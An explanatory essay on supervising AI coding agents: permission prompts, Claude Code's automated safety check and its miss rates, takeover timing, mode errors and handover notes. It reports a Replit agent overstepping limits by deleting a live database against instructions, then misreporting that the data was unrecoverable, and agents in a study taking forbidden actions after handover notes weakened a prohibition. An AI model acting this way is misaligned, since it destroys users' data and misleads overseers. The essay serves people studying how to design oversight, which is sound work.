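Anthropic's *auto mode* for Claude Code shows the effect. In this mode, a language model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the supervisor and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the check flags 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones, so the share of its flags that are right is

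83 ÷ (83 + 400) ≈ 17%.

It is a coincidence that this equals the miss rate. The share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are, which nobody knows precisely.

| Dangerous actions | Correct flags per 100,000 actions | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The miss rate matters much less here. The estimate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, but the middle row would only range from 15% to 19%.

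A prompt before every command is like an alarm that always sounds. No dangerous command runs without a prompt, but if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms.

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Earlier research cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people similarly pay less attention to computer security warnings they have seen many times. This is partly reasonable, since checking any one prompt will probably reveal nothing, but the prompt that matters may look just like the others.

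An aid can be unreliable enough to do more harm than good. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at a reliability of about 0.75, citing a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Below that level, people may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

That threshold is too low for permission checks. A reliability of 0.75 roughly means that the aid is right three-quarters of the time, on both dangerous and safe actions. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of every 100,000 actions the aid would flag 75 dangerous ones and almost 25,000 safe ones. Only 0.3% of its flags would be right, and few people would keep reading them.

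### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reports an experiment comparing people with the company's automatic check. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

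Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both human approval and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People refused six (5%) of the 116 commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have been hard for both people and the check to identify as dangerous, which would make people least useful on the commands the check misses.

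The total of 943 also depends on the assumption that people would judge just as carefully if they knew a check was running. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave people a fairly accurate automatic aid that reported how certain it was, and found that they combined its judgement with their own poorly, much less efficiently than pairs of people worked together. They used the aid too little, whereas a programmer with an automatic check might rely on it too much. In both cases, the person and the machine together would do worse than expected from their separate scores.

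Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. Fading attention is a plausible explanation for the testers' decline and is consistent with the older experiments on complacency. But testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the drop may partly reflect a different mix of people.

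The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in letting agents work longer without interruption. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% needs to be read with the rate of false flags, which comes from different data.

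Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, such as changing a live database, where serious accidents are more likely in either mode. The percentages also depend on what led the system to flag sessions in each mode.

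Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment with planted commands. The programmer Simon Willison discussed it the next day in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that constant approval tires people out and that the check is better than asking them to click "OK" every few steps. He also noted that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the check resists deliberate attacks.

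### Why do people refuse plans more often than actions?

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests to approve single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic interprets the 3% refusal rate as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence for this. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor who refused only dangerous actions would refuse 0.1% of requests, so people who refuse 3% could be too cautious. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

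Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing an action. A programmer may reject a plan because she wants a smaller repair, and a plan is easy to change before work has begun. Refusing a command interrupts the work and leaves it unclear whether she objects to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that tools let people specify which they mean. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have approved out of fatigue. Finally, the people who ask for a plan may be the ones who intend to read it.

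Another explanation is that people can understand plans, which are usually in ordinary language, but not commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which non-technical users typically can't judge, and that some show only "Allow this action?" Even a technical user may learn little from a prompt that names the script to be run but doesn't describe what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 the prompts had given them too little information.

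In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, and nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

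Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
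| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the information by consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. People therefore approve some unsafe requests because they lack the facts, and inattention can't be the whole explanation. But even with the best version, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

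Careful approval also takes time. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and each decision takes 33 seconds, a programmer spends more than nine hours on prompts for every dangerous request she sees. On these figures, she would still approve it about one time in four. She might do worse, because she would see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did and so have less reason to be suspicious.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

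People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that exceeded the task. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task. These participants blocked 54% of the seven, so they did no better with fewer prompts.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked only 40% of excessive actions overall. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable. Participants may have been happy with some of the excessive actions. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the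 agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, and 59.6% of excessive actions in Yan's first group. Part of the gap may be because bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's experiment, where testers saw one per session, while participants in the other studies saw six in 12 or seven in 18. The studies also differed in their participants, the wording of the prompts and how harmful the actions were, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap rarity explains.

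Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). This remained true after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

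Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Looking at the changes may give people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to look. All these answers are self-reported, and people may not notice how carelessly they approve actions.

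### Supervising the check

Claude Code's auto mode removes most approval prompts. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without an automated check. Most other actions go through a quick first check that errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reviews anything the first one flags.

The first pass alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of safe ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, it would produce about 8,600 flags, 93 of them correct. The second pass cuts the false flags from about 8,500 to 400, but it also lets through ten more dangerous actions. Anthropic chose this balance because a check that kept interrupting would recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

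When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After a false flag, the agent can therefore usually try again without involving the supervisor. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in an automated process with nobody to ask, the run ends instead.

Chance alone would rarely trigger this return. At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, twenty false flags would take about 5,000 safe actions on average. If flags were independent, any three safe actions in a row would all be flagged about once in 16 million times. In practice flags are related, because an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the check wrongly treats part of the job as dangerous.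 The supervisor has to work out which, perhaps after hours without a prompt, and this is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

The supervisor also has new work before the run. She can tell the check which servers and code repositories to trust, and which actions it must never allow. Her instructions guide the agent, and the check also uses them to decide what she has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up old branches" could refer to spare copies of the code on her own computer or to copies that her colleagues share. An instruction this vague can lead the agent to delete the wrong copies and the check to allow the deletion.

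*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on instructions like this, using 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Of the 253 actions examined that changed something, the system let through 81% of those it should have stopped, some without consulting the check. Among the 160 actions that the check did examine, it missed 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because the tasks were different. Anthropic has changed the check since their test in April. Still, a supervisor who expects it to catch 83% or 89% of dangers in her own work may be badly wrong, especially if she tends to give loose instructions.

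She may never learn that she is wrong. If the check flags a safe action, she can see that it was blocked, but if it misses an unsafe one, that action looks just like a safe one until something breaks. To judge how much she can trust the check, she would have to examine a sample of the actions it allowed, and only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they logged or audited what their agents did.

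Many people now have this second machine to supervise without having chosen it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the built-in default on every plan. Without auto mode, many users would probably not have reviewed each action carefully. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

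Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if such requests are rare and well explained, so that a person has time to think about each one. It is less reassuring if the request is one line of code among fifty others. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That makes them less useful for some jobs, but the protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad command.

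### Who takes the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

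Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who supervise AI agents. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent would request permission before consequential actions. In their view, a user who is accountable for an agent's work but can't see how it made its decisions is "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

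Suppose that late in the afternoon, after sixty harmless requests, the programmer in the online shop approves a script that miscalculates several hundred orders. The log contains her name and the time she clicked. It probably doesn't show that the prompt gave only the script's name, or that her employer expected her to do other work while the agent ran. Her manager may conclude that she was careless, even though 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous. When most people fail at a task, replacing one person is unlikely to help, and whoever designed the task bears some responsibility.

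An approver can still deserve part of the blame. She may have ignored a clear warning, or switched off the prompts on a live database to save time. A moral crumple zone puts too much blame on the person, whereas Shneiderman feared the opposite mistake of blaming the computer. It is fairer to judge each party by what it could have known and done. Passi and Singh want employers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. They also want independent reviews of incidents, with access to the relevant records.

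Automatic approval makes it harder to blame a single person's approval, because no person approved the action. The company that built the check, the employer who enabled it and the programmer who wrote a vague instruction may all have contributed. The programmer is still the easiest to blame, particularly if the product came with a warning that the check does not remove all risk.

She may also blame herself, because someone who felt in control throughout will find it hard to argue afterwards that she wasn't. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control, although between 40% and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead.

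## What happens when a person takes over?

A supervisor finds out how much control she has when she tries to use it. A takeover has five steps: she notices that something is wrong, decides whether to step in, stops the machine or holds it still, works out the state of the job, and acts. If the danger continues while the machine is on hold, the takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + decide + hold + understand + act < time until serious harm.

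If pausing the machine removes the danger, only noticing, deciding and pausing have to happen before the deadline. A programmer who pauses a coding agent can usually take as long as she likes to understand its work. A driver on a motorway can't stop in the fast lane to think, so all five steps have to happen in time.

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then signal the driver to resume control.

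### How long do drivers take?

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored a simulated car in normal motorway conditions. The car prompted them to take control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Claims Journal (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

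The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advised designers to plan for the full range of takeover times as well as the average. If nine drivers take 3 seconds and one takes 12, the average is 3.9 seconds. A car that gives everyone 6 seconds allows more than the average, but not enough for the tenth driver to take control.

Most experiments find much shorter take-over times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. They also compared conditions within individual studies.

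| Condition | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Looking at something else with hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Having already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 s shorter |
| Receiving a request instead of having to spot the hazard | 0.58 s shorter |
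| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it (few studies) | 1.41 s shorter |

Drivers take longer to take over partly because they have more time available. In 25 earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. The slowest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Nothing in Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment required drivers to hurry, so their figure of 25.7 seconds doesn't show that any driver needed that long. The short times from emergencies can understate how long drivers need, because a driver who brakes after one second may not yet know what is happening.

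According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, less than 7 seconds' warning is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over from the car. According to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time can suit every driver. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. The buffer has to be moderate, because a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

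Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and Liang and colleagues note that times on the road can differ substantially from times in a simulator. The drivers' times also don't show how long a person needs to take over from a software agent. But the effect of practice is relevant to anyone who supervises agents, because a single earlier takeover shortened drivers' takeover times by about as much as putting down the phone did.

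### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends, and Liang and colleagues found two common definitions in their review. Some researchers count the driver as having taken over when she is physically ready, for instance with her hands on the wheel. Others wait for her first deliberate input, which they usually detect from a turn of the wheel or brake pedal pressure beyond 10%. Studies in the review found that the time to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

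Neither definition measures whether the driver understands what is going on. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that their meta-analysis covered how long people took to take over, not how well they did it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* adds another period, *stabilisation*, in which the driver deals with the hazard and settles back into manual driving. It cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision, and a measure of time alone would have counted these as successful takeovers.

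How a driver takes over may depend more on the situation than on what the driver was doing before. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment that varied both the hazard and the driver's secondary task. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to a crash ahead than to a pedestrian, and conversation or a memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. The crash may have been easier to respond to because a wreck stays still, while drivers have to predict where a pedestrian will go.

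The loss of Air France flight 447 shows that a person can take the controls quickly without understanding the situation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, one pilot took the controls within seconds. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

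The airspeed readings recovered in about a minute, when the crew had over three minutes left. They never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. A stall warning had sounded, but it was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could restart the warning.

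This handover was abrupt, and reacting faster would not have helped the pilots. The autopilot disconnected when its instruments were least reliable, and the pilots received no summary of what it had been doing or why it had stopped. They had also been monitoring rather than flying, so they had little recent sense of how the aircraft was handling.

### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one, such as typing a password with caps lock on. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined why these errors become harder to avoid in supervisory control. Caps lock changes only when someone presses the key, but an aircraft's automation can change mode by itself when it reaches a target altitude or detects a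 fault. The supervisor therefore has to know what every mode does and keep track of which one is active.

A mode error can also be a failure to act. A pilot who thinks the automation will level off at the right altitude has no reason to intervene, and the mistake becomes visible only when the aircraft keeps climbing.

An A330's computers normally prevent the pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the aircraft stalls. When the airspeed readings disagreed during the handover on Flight 447, the flight controls switched to a mode without that protection. The pilot may have expected the protection to still be there, but nobody can establish what he believed, so a mode error is a plausible but unproven part of the explanation.

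Coding agents have many modes, and some mode changes happen without an instruction from the supervisor. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. A programmer who leaves for lunch expecting the agent to continue may come back to find it waiting. It is more dangerous to think the agent is only drafting a plan when it is waiting to run a command. A programmer who replies "yes, good" to what she thinks is a plan may approve a command that changes a database.

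A takeover creates its own mode error if the person thinks the agent has stopped when it has only stopped writing messages. For example, she opens the discount function and starts repairing it while a command that the agent started earlier is still rewriting the same file.

### Pausing, redirecting, taking over and stopping

The interface determines which kinds of intervention are easy. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified two mechanisms for transferring control. *Interruption* lets the user pause or stop the agent. *Takeover* lets the user work directly where the agent was working, such as in a browser window, or do one of the steps in its plan. Both can usefully be divided further by what the agent does afterwards.

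| Intervention | What the agent does next | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits, and can continue from the same point | Files or websites change while it waits |
| Redirect | Continues with a new instruction | It keeps following parts of the old plan |
| Take over | Waits or ends while the person does the work | The person misunderstands the half-finished job, or the agent later relies on an outdated record |
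| Stop | Ends the run | The job stays half done |

None of the four determines what happens to an action that has already begun when a person takes over. Feng and colleagues list the options: the system can abort the action at once, let the agent finish the current step, or provide a safe way to undo recent steps. The best choice depends on the action.

Suppose the agent is running a script that recalculates 600 stored orders, and the programmer presses stop after 250. If the harness kills the script at once, the first 250 orders have new totals and the rest have old ones, except that the order in progress may have a new total but an old tax amount. Letting the script finish that order would leave every order either fully updated or unchanged. If the database groups all 600 changes into one transaction, an interruption cancels them all. Stopping the script won't recall any instructions it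 has already sent to a payment company.

A supervisor should usually pause the agent before trying to understand what it did. Suppose the agent's script is working through 600 orders and damaging 50 a minute. If she notices after 4 minutes, 200 orders are already damaged. If she then reads the code without stopping the script, all 600 will be damaged eight minutes later. Pausing first matters whenever the harm grows with time. The exception is an action that does more damage half finished than complete, such as moving files from one server to another without keeping copies.

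Some actions happen too quickly for a person to take over. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. It was too late for a takeover to prevent the deletion, and a person who believed the report would have given up on data she could still get back.

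*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies in which drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car after taking over in some situations. For those situations, the researchers recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver to take over. The equivalent for a coding agent is a harness that blocks the deletion of a live database, since a supervisor would almost certainly press the stop button too late.

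Feng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring controls such as interruption and takeover, partly so that developers can't remove them for convenience. They catalogued what interfaces offer but did not observe anyone using the controls under pressure. Their work shows that designers can build these controls, but not how often people use them in time.

### What does a successor need to know?

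When the programmer stops the agent, she is left with a half-finished repair that she did not write. Developers in Park and colleagues' study made such repairs by hand when that was quicker, but nobody measured how long they took to understand the agent's work. In most of the experiments on handover information, another agent took over instead of a person.

| Study | Who hands over | Who takes over |
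|---|---|---|
| Studies of automated driving | A car or a simulator | A person |
| *Handoff Debt* | An agent | Another agent |
| *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* | An agent | Another agent |
| *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* | An agent | Another agent |
| *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* | A person, with help from software | Nobody; the researchers estimated how useful the report would be |

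In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort a successor spends rediscovering what its predecessor had already found. They had an agent start 75 programming tasks and interrupted it at up to three points in each: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave them 181 half-finished jobs. Agents based on three different models each took over every job four times, with a different amount of information each time, for a total of 2,172 takeovers.

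Each cell gives the median number of events (the successor's actions and their results), then the share of jobs with a correct final state.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 99; 46.4% | 49; 42.5% | 175; 34.3% |
| The code and a full log | 41; 52.5% | 21; 49.2% | 73; 49.2% |
| The code and a written summary | 53; 51.4% | 33; 44.2% | 123; 43.6% |
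| The code and notes under fixed headings | 55; 50.8% | 39; 43.6% | 125; 44.8% |

Information about the earlier work saved the successors a lot of effort but improved their results less. The full log saved the most effort. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains in correct results from summaries and notes were small enough to be due to chance. The percentages also overstate what the successors achieved, because in 61 of the 181 jobs the code was already correct and they only had to avoid breaking it. Of the 110 jobs that still needed finishing, successors with the code alone completed between 14% and 24%, depending on the model, and the most helpful information raised this to between 24% and 28%.

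Successors without any history needed the most effort when they took over after a failed test. The code then contains a change made in response to the failure, but no record of what failed or why the change seemed sensible. A programmer taking over at that point would lack the same information.

The agents' best solution, giving the successor the full log, would not work for a person taking over. The log added roughly 80,000 characters to the successor's starting information. That is about 13,000 words, or nearly an hour of reading, and much of it would be command output. The summaries added about 2,600 characters, which a person could read in two minutes. She probably needs a summary first, with the log available for checking particular points.

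Reading only the end of the log is a poor way for a person to take over a task. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models either the last part of an agent's record or an organised account of the same length, listing facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. In 217 of 300 programming tasks, the earlier part of the record mentioned at least one file that mattered for the repair, while the last part mentioned none. All six models were better at finding the relevant code with the organised account.

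In a separate set of 739 invented tasks, the models had to continue the agent's work without repeating completed steps or dropping earlier decisions. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of these tasks when given the recent messages, 52.1% when given the organised account and 57.9% when given the full history. The organised account therefore made up about half the difference between the recent messages and the full history.

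### When a prohibition turns into a remark

A handover note can include every important fact but omit what the successor must not do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, an agent wants to send a supplier a summary of security controls, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent correctly identifies the problem. The handover note then describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

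The reviewing agent had recognised the problem in all 1,296 trials of the main experiment. When the note included the prohibition unchanged, the next agent never took the forbidden action. When the note deferred responsibility for the problem, the prohibition lost its force in 76.7% of trials and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of prohibitions but led to forbidden actions less often, at 31.9%.

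Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring four items: the instruction to stop, the condition that would lift it, the person responsible, and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also brought the rate to zero, while restoring only the missing condition left it at 73.4%. A successor can set aside the fact that approval is missing more easily than an order not to send.

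These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues wrote some of the conditions to put pressure on the prohibition, and they told the receiving agent to treat the note as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking, so an agent that ignored a caveat was partly following instructions. Nobody has run the experiment on people. A human successor might be more suspicious and ask about the approval, or she might be in a hurry and be glad to see the word "formality".

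*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) studies people handing over work rather than taking it over. Participants worked on several tasks in a simulated space, under time pressure and with interruptions, and then wrote a report for a successor. The researchers' software compared each report with the system's log, marked where each fact came from, flagged contradictions and produced a combined report.

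Across 13 such handovers, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either the person's account or the log alone. A language model simply given both sources preserved about as much but introduced substantially more false information. Bishop and colleagues estimated usefulness from how much searching a report would save, but no successor actually used a report. The people's accounts also contained strategic advice that could not be found in the log and that the scoring did not count.

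A programmer who takes over the discount repair could use a note that combines these findings. The note would list the changed files, the last test and its result, the explanations the agent has ruled out, and any command still running. It would mark which entries come from the tool's log and which from the agent's own account, since the agent may be wrong about what it did. It would also keep "do not change the payment system" worded as an order. Experiments give some support for each part, but nobody has tested whether such a note helps a person take over from an agent.

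### When should a person take control back?

The programmer also has to decide whether a mistake is serious enough to justify taking over. Yan and colleagues treat this as a problem of accumulated risk. An agent that has just made one error may be more likely to make another, because the error stays in its record and misleads it later. In an example session, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had located it. Later it reported that part of the project's setup was missing, although it had already read the file containing that part.

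They describe this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

rate of new errors = normal rate + the sum of what remains of each past error's effect.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.5 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 1 an hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. If the agent made one error an hour ago and another just now, its current rate is 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 errors an hour. After two hours without errors, the rate falls to just under 0.6. A supervisor who follows this reasoning would take over after a cluster of errors and give control back after an error-free period.

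The idea has some support. In coding sessions from five projects and in a separate set of 950 agent runs, models that included past errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. But the coding test data contained only 52 errors, the error labels were provisional, and the analysis was exploratory. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard stretch of work could produce several.

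In the full model, either a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to spend on checking, or the agent works alone. The best policy balances the quality of the project against the person's time, the effort spent on checking, and penalties for each handover and for instability.

This doesn't produce a rule such as "take over after the third error". The policy sets a *switching rate*, and the actual moment of takeover is random:

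chance of a takeover within a given time = 1 − e^(−rate × time).

At a rate of six takeovers an hour, the average wait is 10 minutes, and the chance of a takeover within 5 minutes is about 39%. Such a rate can describe how a supervisor shifts her attention over a long project, but it is far too slow for an emergency stop. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

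The policy was tested only in simulation. Whether the agent or the person started in control, it scored better than never handing over control. But the right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that started with the agent in control, the person's share of the time changed as follows:

| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly errors lead to more errors (half or one and a half times the standard value) | 0.9% | 73.6% |
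| Fixed cost of the person's time (25% below or above the standard value) | 76.0% | 13.7% |

A company that misjudged the cost of its programmers' time by 25% could therefore get very different advice. Nobody has measured how strongly a particular agent's errors lead to more errors.

Two further assumptions favour taking over. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens, whereas participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left most of the silent defects in their code. The model also applies a penalty to each handover but assumes that the person works effectively as soon as she has control. The pilots of flight 447 had control almost at once but never understood the stall. A more realistic model would include delayed detection, which the researchers leave to future work, and a period after each takeover when the person is more likely than usual to make mistakes.

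## How are an agent's mistakes undone?

Taking over can prevent further damage, but it doesn't repair what the agent has already done. A programmer who stops a faulty script after 250 of 600 orders still has 250 wrong totals in her database. She could return to a saved state (*rollback*) by reloading last night's copy of the orders. She could also keep the current state and fix only what is wrong (*forward correction*) by recalculating the 250 totals. If customers have already paid too much, she can't reverse that, but she can offset it with a refund (*compensation*).

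### Rollback, forward correction and compensation

Robots can rarely use rollback. If SUPERMAN's arm drops a nut into the mud, restoring a saved file won't put the nut back on the bolt. The arm has to recover from its current situation, so it needs to work out what went wrong. An empty grip could mean the hand is in the wrong place, the nut has slipped, or someone has already removed it, and each calls for a different next step. Kortenkamp's robot began to address this by looking for an object again whenever an operation failed.

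Edits in a text editor are much easier to reverse. *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (1984), by James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider, treats a session as a script, the list of commands the user has given so far. To undo a command, the system returns to the state it would have reached without that command in the script. This works as long as the system controls everything the commands change. If an agent has e-mailed a customer who has read the message, removing "send the e-mail" from the script won't undo that.

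Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's "Sagas" (1987) dealt with database jobs that take too long to run as a single all-or-nothing transaction. They split such a job into steps that take effect one at a time, and paired each step T with a compensating step C. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

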